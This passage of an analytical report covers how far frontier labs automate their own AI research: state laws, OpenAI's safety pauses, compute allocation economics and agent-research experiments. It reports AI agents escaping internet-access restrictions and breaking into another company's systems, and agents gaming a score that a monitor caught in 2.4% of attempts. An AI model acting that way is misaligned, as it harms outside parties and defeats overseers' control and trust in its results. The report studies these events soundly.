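| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Published framework; risk summaries, normally every three months; reports of critical incidents within 15 days | Only if the company's own framework does |
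| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Published framework; risk summaries, normally every three months; reports of critical incidents within 72 hours; disclosure statement | Only if the company has not filed its statement, or if its own framework does |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Published framework; regular risk summaries; reports of critical incidents within 72 hours; yearly audit | Only if the company's own framework does |

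The duty to report incidents is also narrow. In California and New York, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or catastrophic damage, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent can therefore do many things its developer never intended without the developer having to report them.

### Limits that laboratories set themselves

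In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI repeatedly found that its models had got past restrictions on their internet access, and in the worst case agents had broken into another company's systems. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose that break-in, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. OpenAI then voluntarily placed limits on its research, which slowed the work more than any of the laws above would have.

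OpenAI described the effects in *Research acceleration* (2026). On 20 July it shut down the container service it used for training. Containers are closed-off environments where a model can run code. OpenAI needs them for much of its reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. It soon restored the service with many more restrictions, but used much less computing for reinforcement learning while teams adapted. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. It had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

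OpenAI restricted Astra again on 7 August, after early evidence that it might have reached "critical" cyber capability, a level defined in the company's own safety rules. Staff could then run Astra only in research environments with higher security. In the following week, the computing allotted to Astra-class work fell by a further 59.2%. Computing for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

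These three figures are enough to work out how the computing was divided. If *A* and *O* are the computing for Astra and for other models before the restriction, then 0.172 × *O* = 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*, so *O* was about 2.9 times *A*. About 25 of every 100 chips in the work that OpenAI analysed were therefore used for Astra and 75 for other models. A week later, about 10 were used for Astra and 87 for other models. The restriction removed more than half of the computing for Astra, but total computing fell by only about 2%.

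Restricting one model thus moved OpenAI's research to other models and barely reduced total computing use. The July shutdown had a much larger effect because it removed a service that many kinds of training shared. A government that wanted to slow AI research would likewise achieve less by restricting only the most dangerous model than by removing a shared service, because a laboratory could give the restricted model's chips to the next most capable one.

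The Next Web article *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* adds that the company in this case wanted the restriction to work. A lab that resented an outside rule would have more reason to look for ways around it.

However, the figures cover a single week and count chips, not results. A researcher who had planned an experiment on Astra may have learned much less from running another one on an older model, so research may have slowed even though the chips stayed in use. The figures cover training and experiments on Astra, but not how much staff used it as an agent in their own work. Researchers who lose access to the newest model for that work can also usually return to the previous one, so the restriction shortens the laboratory's access lead without ending its use of AI.

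OpenAI's safeguards also place a lasting burden on its work. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company estimated that monitoring its models takes about 20% as much computing as running them. Staff are supposed to pause work if they cannot dismiss an urgent monitoring alarm within 30 minutes. After the July shutdown, OpenAI decided case by case which kinds of work could resume, and on 18 August many uses of Astra in training and testing had still not resumed. This process was much like approval in regulated industries, except that OpenAI wrote the rules and could change them very quickly.

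OpenAI stopped work again in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training of the most advanced models resumed on 1 October, though OpenAI announced this only on 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that the pause lasted 11 days and also covered running these models inside the company, so it is the clearest case of a limit on internal use itself. Eleven days is short compared with the years that IDx needed, but it would use up about a quarter of a 42-day access lead like the one Anthropic had with Mythos Preview.

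Other laboratories do not have to make the same choice. In August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A laboratory that pauses alone may fall behind those that continue, so it has a reason to keep its pauses short. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that laboratories and countries should start building tools to coordinate the pace of development.

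### Will outside rules stay light?

In less than a year, three American states passed laws on the most capable AI models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes them as in effect a national standard, because the law firm thought a federal law was unlikely soon. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law and has since argued that governments should require laboratories to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself. But OpenAI is supporting disclosure, which burdens a laboratory far less than having to wait for approval.

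Proposed rules may also never take effect. According to Fist and colleagues, the American government used emergency powers in January 2024 to collect information from AI developers and proposed a permanent reporting rule that September, but never completed it. In August 2026, several bills that would cover internal use were pending in Congress. The AI Incident Reporting Act, for example, would require a report when an unreleased model shows, without prompting, that it can greatly speed up AI research. The requirements for internal use that Fist and colleagues describe cover reporting risks and incidents and protecting employees who raise concerns. None would require a laboratory to get permission before using a model.

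*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, an October report from the American research organisation RAND, found that laboratories do not systematically report how much of their research they have automated, how much computing goes to experiments directed by AI, or how much AI's own ideas contribute to better models (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Regulators would need much of this information to set a sensible limit. Sarma and colleagues also treat research agents as a security problem, because they have an insider's access to a laboratory's code, data and models. An attacker who took over such an agent could subtly influence later AI systems. This gives governments a reason to regulate internal use even if they do not want to slow research.

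In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. The Institute for Progress has since proposed a policy that goes further than reporting. Under the proposal, by Fist and colleagues, experts would first identify which kinds of automated research carry severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a laboratory crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move computing and staff to other work, such as making AI research safer, helping society withstand new risks, serving customers or developing applications.

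Moving chips from research to customers would weaken the pattern the argument predicts, since the rest of the economy would gain computing capacity while AI research lost some. OpenAI's figures show why the thresholds would have to be broad. If they covered only one model or one type of experiment, most of the computing could move to similar research that they didn't cover. Fist and colleagues write that AI could still improve much faster under their plan than it does today, and they want near-term policies that have few downsides if the risks turn out to be small.

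The British government has proposed international rules. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems. His office set out four aims in *We need to draw a line in the sand*: people can tell when AI goes wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage the risks; and AI serves the public good. Independent checks could cover models that a laboratory never releases. For now, Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered them evaluations by Britain's AI Security Institute, which warned him in a letter about AI that builds its successors. He has not announced a law requiring laboratories to seek approval for internal use.

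Burnham wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" while Britain leads it in 2027. He acknowledged that the world could not wait until the leaders' summit that November to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. After an agreement, each country would have to turn the principles into rules. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, four months after the summit. At the pace governments are moving, laboratories will probably have to report more about internal use in the next two years, but they are unlikely to need permission for it unless a serious accident speeds up legislation. Until they need permission, their own pauses are likely to delay internal use more than the law does.

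## What a laboratory gains by using AI on its own research

A laboratory that is free to use its own models still has to decide whether its chips should run agents for its researchers or for paying customers. The fourth premise of the argument is that faster research benefits the laboratory enough to justify giving the chips to the researchers.

### Who pays and who benefits

Suppose a law firm charges $400 an hour, and AI cuts a contract review from ten hours to four. The firm pays for the tool, but most of the benefit goes to the client, who saves $2,400. The firm loses that amount in fees unless it finds more work or changes how it charges. The junior lawyers who have to use the tool have reason to resist it, because they lose six of the hours that count towards their bonuses.

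A laboratory that uses AI in its research pays for the AI and keeps much of the gain. In *The Work Now Within Reach*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), wrote that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped cut the cost of serving customers by 20%. If serving customers costs $10 billion a year, that cut saves $2 billion, and the laboratory keeps the money until competition forces its prices down. Friar did not estimate how much of the saving engineers would have found without the model.

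Laboratory staff also gain, because they own stock. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Researchers may still fear that they are automating their own jobs, but so far the laboratories have kept hiring. Anthropic's workforce grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

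High pay also reflects how few people can do this research. A laboratory may need years to find twice as many experienced researchers, but it can give its current researchers more AI agents within a day.

Competition makes speed more valuable. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* reports that Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, said in an interview that customers switch immediately when a new version of Opus, one of the company's leading models, comes out. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, which is about $5.65 billion a month. If releasing a model one month earlier won or kept a tenth of one month's revenue, the earlier release would be worth about $565 million.

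Anthropic has told investors that its future depends on this kind of speed. In October 2026 it filed an S-1, the document an American company submits before first selling shares to the public. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company claims it would otherwise lose to its rivals. A company selling shares has reason to make its plan sound exciting, but it can face lawsuits if it misleads investors.

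### How to divide the chips

The choice between sales and research has a simple form. Let *C* be a laboratory's total computing capacity, *q* the part that serves customers, and *r* = *C* − *q* the part it uses for research. Let *R*(*q*) be the profit from sales before the cost of the chips, and *V*(*r*) what the laboratory expects the research to be worth. If each extra unit of capacity adds less than the one before, the total *R*(*q*) + *V*(*r*) is highest when

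*R*′(*q*) = *V*′(*r*),

where *R*′ and *V*′ are the amounts that one more unit of capacity would add in each use. In other words, the last unit earns the same in both.

For example, a laboratory might have 100 racks of chips, 40 serving customers and 60 doing research. One more rack would earn $3 million a year from customers or $4 million from research, so the laboratory gains about $1 million a year by moving a rack to research. As it moves more racks, it has to run less promising experiments and turn away better-paying customers. It stops when the last rack is worth the same in both uses, perhaps $3.5 million a year. It should also rent more racks if they cost less than that.

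The same rule applies within research, where agents that help researchers compete for chips with experiments and with the training of new models.

Stronger rivalry raises *V*′, because the laboratory loses more sales with each month of delay. Unmet demand raises *R*′, because the laboratory could immediately sell the capacity of another rack. Lower running costs usually favour research. Suppose a laboratory uses 50 racks to serve customers and 50 for research. If it cuts the computing needed to serve customers by 20%, it can serve the same customers with 40 racks. Moving the ten freed racks to research increases research capacity by a fifth.

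But cheaper computing can attract more customers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that costs were falling fast, but use was growing even faster and the industry was not buying enough computing to meet demand. In that case, the ten spare racks may go to customers as well.

*V*′ is the hardest term to estimate, because nobody knows what an experiment for next year's model will be worth. A sales manager, by contrast, can see what a rack earned last month. Anthropic partly avoids the problem by setting a minimum amount of computing for model development. According to Podcast Digest, Rao said the company will not go below that minimum even if that makes customers harder to serve. This keeps computing for research from going to customers whose orders are more urgent and whose payments are easier to count.

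### What a researcher's agents cost

In mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000, according to OpenAI. These figures are based on the list prices that outside developers pay. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build its computing systems.

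The table compares these amounts over 250 working days with two assumed levels of yearly pay. The lower is the $500,000 from the earlier example, and the higher, $2 million, adds the average stock award of about $1.5 million.

| | Median researcher | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| AI use per day, at list prices | $600 | $7,000 |
| AI use per year, at list prices | $150,000 | $1.75 million |
| As a share of $500,000 in pay | 30% | 350% |
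| As a share of $2 million in pay | 7.5% | 88% |

If a researcher costs OpenAI $2 million a year and produces work worth exactly that, $150,000 of AI pays for itself once it makes the researcher 7.5% more productive. The heavier user would have to become 88% more productive, which is difficult. The required improvement is smaller if a researcher's work is worth more than it costs, as a laboratory presumably hopes.

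In April 2026, Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, exceeded its monthly spending on staff for the first time, according to a Business Standard report on an amended version of the company's S-1. The staff figure excludes stock awards, and the Claude figure includes use by sales and operations staff as well as researchers.

All these comparisons use list prices, which, as the newsletter The Rundown AI notes, do not show what OpenAI actually pays to run its agents. The cost depends on how the chips would otherwise be used. If they would be idle, as they might be at night when few customers are working, the laboratory is already paying for them, and running the agents adds little cost beyond electricity. If customers are waiting to use the chips, the cost is the revenue the laboratory gives up, which could be the full $600.

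Anthropic's accounts show roughly how far apart these costs can be. In the first half of 2026, it kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If OpenAI's costs were similar, $600 of use at list prices would cost about $90 to run. The median researcher's agents would then cost $22,500 a year instead of $150,000, and the heavier user's about $262,500. Even when chips are scarce, list prices may somewhat overstate the lost revenue, because large customers often negotiate discounts.

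### How laboratories divide their computing

The research group Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on computing for training in 2024, $1 billion on computing for research and $1.8 billion on computing to serve customers. Research and training therefore made up about 69% of the total. Most of that share went to experiments and other research, and less went to the final training of the models OpenAI released.

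Those figures are from when OpenAI was much smaller, and the balance is different in newer estimates. The company spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024, based on figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). It has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Laboratory and period | Research and training | Serving customers | Source |
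|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 69% | about 31% | Epoch AI, from press reports |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | Epoch AI, from reported figures |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 60% | about 40% | Epoch AI, from press reports |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 66%, including internal use | at most 27%, plus up to 7% for free users | Tom's Hardware, partly estimated from the S-1 |

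The last row is the best current evidence, because it comes mostly from a company's own accounts. Of the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in those six months, at least $5.93 billion, or about 66%, went to training, research and internal use. A year earlier, the share was about 52%.

The two companies seem to have moved in opposite directions. OpenAI's products have about a billion users, many of whom pay nothing, so growing use may have taken up a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and training still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

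Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the cost of serving paying customers grew only 2.3-fold. Research computing could therefore grow fivefold while sales were rising rapidly, as the allocation rule predicts when running costs fall.

These shares are rough. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Epoch AI thinks the computing this uses could equal up to 25% of OpenAI's own. If the estimates leave this computing out, adding the full 25% would raise the customers' share in 2025 from half to about 60%.

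None of the estimates separates spending on the agents that researchers use from spending on experiments and training, so they show how much laboratories invest in research but not how much of that goes to automating it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes the allocation of computing as one of three measures that would help the public follow AI development.

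### Would customers pay more?

If customers are waiting, a laboratory may earn more by selling computing time than by using it for research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made $16.29 billion in sales and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, or about $6.84 in sales for each dollar spent. Anthropic also wrote in its S-1 that customers consistently wanted more computing than it had, according to Tom's Hardware. If another dollar spent on serving customers had brought in as much as the average dollar, each dollar of computing used for research would have cost Anthropic about $6.84 in sales.

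The actual loss was probably smaller, because Anthropic may already have been serving its best-paying customers, and its cloud partners take part of the revenue. But even half that amount would be a lot to give up. The objection fits the view of economists Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary work across the economy.

Anthropic could have used more of its computing to serve customers, but it gave most of it to research. If its managers put computing where they expected it to be worth most, they must have thought the last dollar spent on research was worth at least as much as the sale they gave up. They could be wrong, but they had a good reason to think so, because a laboratory that neglects research will soon lose sales if customers switch as soon as a better model appears.

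A laboratory can also ease part of the conflict by buying more computing. Rijo reported that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, and that this cost significantly more than computing it had ordered years ahead. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's total spending on computing that quarter at nearly $10 billion, so short-term computing made up about half. This spending, together with a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations, helped turn an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic manages its computing as a single pool, so we can't tell from the loss whether the extra chips went mainly to customers or to researchers.

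Researchers' agents also seem to need only a small part of a laboratory's computing. At OpenAI, a tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 of computing a day through agents, and another 40% use at least $600. Even if the other half used nothing, the average would be at least $940 a day, or $235,000 over 250 working days. A thousand researchers would then use at least $235 million a year at list prices, about 0.5% of the $50 billion OpenAI has committed to spending on computing in 2026. The actual figure could be several times higher, because the heaviest users may spend far more than $7,000. Even so, OpenAI could probably give its researchers all the agents they now use without noticeably reducing sales.

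Today's AI agents mostly write code and find out why a run has failed, so they can save a researcher's time without having better ideas than people do. This weakens an argument in Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, an essay from early 2025. The essay guessed that a laboratory would use about 60% of its computing to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% for experiments. It argued that an AI researcher would take chips away from experiments, so a laboratory should run no copies of one unless its ideas were better than the best human's. That reasoning makes sense for an AI that replaces the person who chooses the experiments, but not for agents that help that person carry them out.

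The conflict will worsen if use keeps growing. Anthropic's internal use of Claude, measured at customer prices, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, according to Business Standard. If OpenAI's researchers used ten times as much AI next year and its total computing did not grow, their AI use would rise from 0.5% of that computing to 5%, and managers would have to weigh each agent more carefully against the experiment or customer it displaced.

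### Ideas that reach competitors

A laboratory pays for its discoveries but may not keep them to itself for long. Researchers change employers, some publish their methods, and competitors study each new model to work out how its makers built it. A laboratory that expects competitors to learn its ideas has less reason to fund the research behind them.

A laboratory can gain from using AI agents in its research even if rivals quickly copy its findings. Suppose each finding earns the laboratory $2 million a month until rivals copy it six months later, for a total of $12 million. If agents help the laboratory make twelve findings a year instead of ten, they add $24 million. If rivals need only three months to copy each finding, the agents still add $12 million. Some findings also keep their value after rivals copy them. A laboratory that learns to run its models with less computing still needs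 less computing when its rivals know the method, although competition may force it to lower its prices.

Spending by smaller firms is a partial test of how easily ideas spread. If these firms can copy what the leaders learn, they should need fewer experiments and use a larger share of their research computing for final training. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compared OpenAI with two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax used a larger share for final training than OpenAI, but Z.ai did not, and Epoch AI considered three companies too few to settle the question.

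Leaks reduce what a laboratory earns from its discovery, but they let other laboratories build on it, so AI research as a whole may speed up even when the company that paid for the agents gets little of the benefit. Each laboratory also has to consider that if its rivals use agents and it does not, it would depend on copying them and would always be some months behind.

### Use that managers reward

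A manager may praise researchers for heavy use of agents because it looks modern and is easy to count. If promotions depend on usage, a researcher can start twenty agents before going home and never read what they produce. The $7,000-a-day user might then be doing excellent research or wasting the money.

The available measures cannot show how much a laboratory gains from using AI on its own research. OpenAI warns that the easiest figures to collect, such as the amount of code its teams write, may not track research progress. Its widely quoted count of agents' working days measures how long the agents run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, so an agent stuck on an error for eight hours adds a full day. The investor Tomasz Tunguz compares the agents to a second and third shift in a factory. The company pays for the extra hours, but engineers may spend the next morning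 fixing the agents' mistakes.

A laboratory has reason not to run agents for show, because waste costs it money. When chips are scarce, an agent whose output nobody reads takes computing power from an experiment or a customer, and the people who lose it can be expected to complain. Some of the change at OpenAI would also be hard to produce by running agents for show. Several teams there held regular sessions to help researchers with failed experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions, apparently because researchers now took those problems to agents.

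This reply is weaker when a laboratory has spare capacity, because the chips would otherwise sit idle. It is also weaker when a company is preparing to sell shares. Anthropic told investors in its amended filing that the computing it devotes to internal use speeds up its development, so it may benefit from high internal use even if some of that use achieves nothing. Laboratories have a strong incentive to use AI in research, but they may be doing part of the spending to look like heavy users.

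## Whether AI research is easier for AI to do than other work

The argument's fifth premise is that AI can do much of AI research. But AI can also do much of the work of accountants and lawyers. AI research will therefore change before the rest of the economy only if it is easier for AI than other work, or if laboratories make it easier.

### Work that a computer can score

As Aschenbrenner pointed out, AI researchers can do their work on computers. Much of it is programming, which current models do well. The AI researchers interviewed for Owen's (2024) Epoch AI report, *Automation of AI R&D*, already thought AI could take over engineering more easily than the search for new ideas.

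A computer can also check much of the work. It can run tests on code and measure whether a change in training raises a model's score. An agent can therefore make many attempts and keep the best. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An agent that succeeds 2% of the time has a 95% chance of at least one success in 150 attempts.

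But making many attempts helps much less when the agent can't reliably test which ones succeeded. About three of the 150 will be good. If the test wrongly passes 5% of the bad ones, about seven bad attempts will pass along with the three good ones, and an agent that picks at random from those that pass will choose a good one only about 29% of the time.

The attempts also have to use little time and few resources. A failed experiment on a small model may waste half an hour on one chip, whereas a lawyer who wants to know which of 150 arguments will persuade a judge cannot try them all.

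Laboratories can also train models to do these tasks. In the 2025 essay *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, the AI researcher Daniel Paleka lists some good candidates, such as turning instructions into code, running experiments, looking for bugs and flagging runs that go wrong. These tasks take up much of a researcher's time, and a laboratory can produce many scored examples of each. It can also record what its researchers type and train a model to imitate them. An insurance company could record its clerks in the same way, but it usually doesn't train the models it uses.

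AI has improved quickly on tasks with a known answer. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce the results of a published paper, given the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they did so well that the test was no longer useful for comparing them.

### Work that is hard to score

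CORE-Bench tasks start after somebody has chosen a question, designed a study and decided what the results mean. Paleka argues that nobody knows how to train a model well to make these choices, because evidence about which ideas are good is rare and arrives long after the idea. For example, a researcher might decide in January to study how models remember long conversations, and the resulting method might go into a new model in December, along with fifty other changes. The laboratory then has one unclear result for a year's work, whereas reinforcement learning usually needs thousands of scored attempts.

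Mistakes in interpretation can also go unnoticed. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much of alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend, involves vague tasks whose results people find hard to check. Even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone, automated research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that both people and agents miss. This is somewhat less of a risk in research that aims only to make models more capable, because a method that doesn't work will eventually produce a disappointing model, though the laboratory may have spent months on it by then.

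Agents also still need help with longer tasks. OpenAI found that a researcher had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

Economists who study automation usually divide jobs into tasks. Their standard source is O\*NET, an American database of about 1,000 jobs, but its description of AI research is too vague to show which parts AI can do. One task of a computer scientist, for example, is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposed a more detailed list of over sixty tasks in six phases:

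1. Decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
2. Design research ideas and engineering plans.
3. Build code and data sets.
4. Run training and tests, and keep the chips and services working.
5. Analyse experiments, models and other people's work.
6. Communicate findings, feedback and decisions.

The list also rates how far current AI automates each task, on a scale from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing, and at 1 it is occasionally convenient. At 2 it speeds up parts of a task that a person mostly does, and at 3 it does large parts under close direction. At 4 it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. The three researchers who wrote the list gave the ratings themselves and call them subjective.

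Anthropic has since applied the scale to its own research, using internal messages and other work records. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026, 26% of the work was at level 4, more than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. That leaves more than 64% at level 3, where a person still makes the decisions and puts the pieces together. This is the company's own assessment, but it is based on actual work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that benchmarks may not reflect how much research AI has taken over.

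OpenAI used Epoch AI's phases to sort the text that its researchers' agents produced. In January 2026, most of it was code for research and computing systems. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the text.

By itself, that share is weak evidence of how much planning agents do, because plans are short. A plan for a month's work may fill two pages and the code for it five hundred, so planning would be a tiny share of the text even if agents did all of it. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, which is more direct evidence that agents do little of the deciding.

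### Two experiments with the same model

In the summer of 2026, two groups published experiments in which agents running on the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did AI research. The agents failed in one experiment and did well in the other.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas a language model can adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude, a separate budget for chips, and access to the web. One of each paper's original authors then graded the agent's paper as a conference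 reviewer would, on a scale from 1 to 6.

The papers scored 2 and 1, and the graders rejected both. The agents had handled all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven project collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

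The agents' judgement was much worse. The one working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other ran small tests of six approaches, gave up on all of them within fourteen hours, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The agents could ask an AI reviewer for comments, and it never recommended accepting a draft. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Neither used half of its $3,000. They spent $1,130 and $1,235, according to the trade publication R&D World.

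Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some members of the core team, which includes Kapoor and Narayanan, are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. But when the team repeated one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the same problems appeared. That agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly.

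In the Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents the more sharply defined job of reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, one at a time. These included agreeing with a user's false belief, obeying an instruction hidden in a document, and stating something the model has the information to know is false. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method and, once an AI monitor had approved the code, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could see each other's methods and scores before trying again.

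The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, it measured how much of the distance to a perfect result the training had covered:

(*score* − *baseline*) / (*optimum* − *baseline*).

A model that is honest in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards has covered half the distance to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions across the benchmarks. Unlike an ordinary average, the geometric mean is zero if any one fraction is zero, so an agent could not succeed by ignoring a difficult benchmark. The program also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

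For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

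The comparison favoured the agents. The human researchers could not see a score and revise their method, while the agents' winning attempt was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck may have raised its score. But the low cost of those attempts is still an advantage. Each agent's use of the model cost about $4 an hour, so five agents cost at most $960 for 48 hours, not counting the chips. A human researcher at the study's rate of $150 an hour costs $1,200 for eight hours.

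A smaller test more closely resembled a laboratory's own work. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version trained on this data scored 65% in an automated check of its behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

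### Why the results differed

The two experiments used the same model, so the difference must come mainly from the tasks and how the researchers set them up. In the Anthropic study, people had already chosen the problem, how to measure it and what would count as an improvement. Agents got a score soon after training ended, so they could see when an idea was bad and try something else. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question, and the grade that counted came after they had finished.

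Scoring is only part of the explanation, because those agents also got feedback from an AI reviewer as they worked. The reviewer found many of the faults that the human graders later found, but it listed them among many minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. It also could not identify which new approach would work. Both papers were bad, so the experiment does not show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

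The standards also differed, since a paper for a leading conference has to contribute something new, while a training method only has to improve the scores. A better test, which neither group ran, would give the same agents the same question with and without an automatic score.

Even in the Anthropic study, part of the success came from people's choice of benchmarks. When the agents improved their score on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. They also expect slower progress on problems that appear only when an agent works for days, because each attempt would take much longer than 30 minutes.

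Agents may also game the score instead of doing the work. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem. An agent that tried harder to hide its cheating could do more damage.

Anthropic's own figures suggest AI is improving at less clearly defined work. Claude's success rate on the hardest open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier, according to the news site gentic.news. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that a language model judged whether Claude had succeeded, so an error the model missed could count as a success.

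Newer models may also do better than either experiment suggests. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time because the company had limited the AI research abilities of Claude Fable 5, the version it sold. If lab staff can use such a model without those limits, their advantage over outsiders is larger in AI research than in other work.

### Slow takeoff for AI research, fast takeoff for everything else

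Paleka uses "slow" in his essay's title to mean gradual, not late. He expects laboratories to work constantly on automating AI research, so they would use each easy improvement as soon as it becomes possible. AI research would therefore change early and steadily. Other jobs would get less attention until laboratories had automated their own research, and would then change abruptly. Paleka expects a year or two in which public models could do much more in other fields than anyone has trained or prompted them to do.

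On this view, AI research adopts AI first largely because laboratories choose to work on automating it, and less because it is unusually easy to automate. A comparison with one office job, data entry, tests this view.

| Feature | AI research | Data entry |
|---|---|---|
| Digital work | Almost all | Almost all, once someone has scanned the forms |
| Code | A large part | Very little, but the text is simple |
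| Automatic scoring | Easy for code and many experiments, hard for choices of problem | Easy, by comparison with forms that people have already entered |
| Cost of a failed attempt | Low in a small experiment, high in a large training run | Almost nothing on old forms, possibly a wrong payment on live ones |
| Training on the work | Laboratories own the code and records | Hospitals, banks and insurers own the forms, which are often confidential |
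| Length of a task | Hours to months | Minutes |
| Judgement | A lot in some phases | Little |

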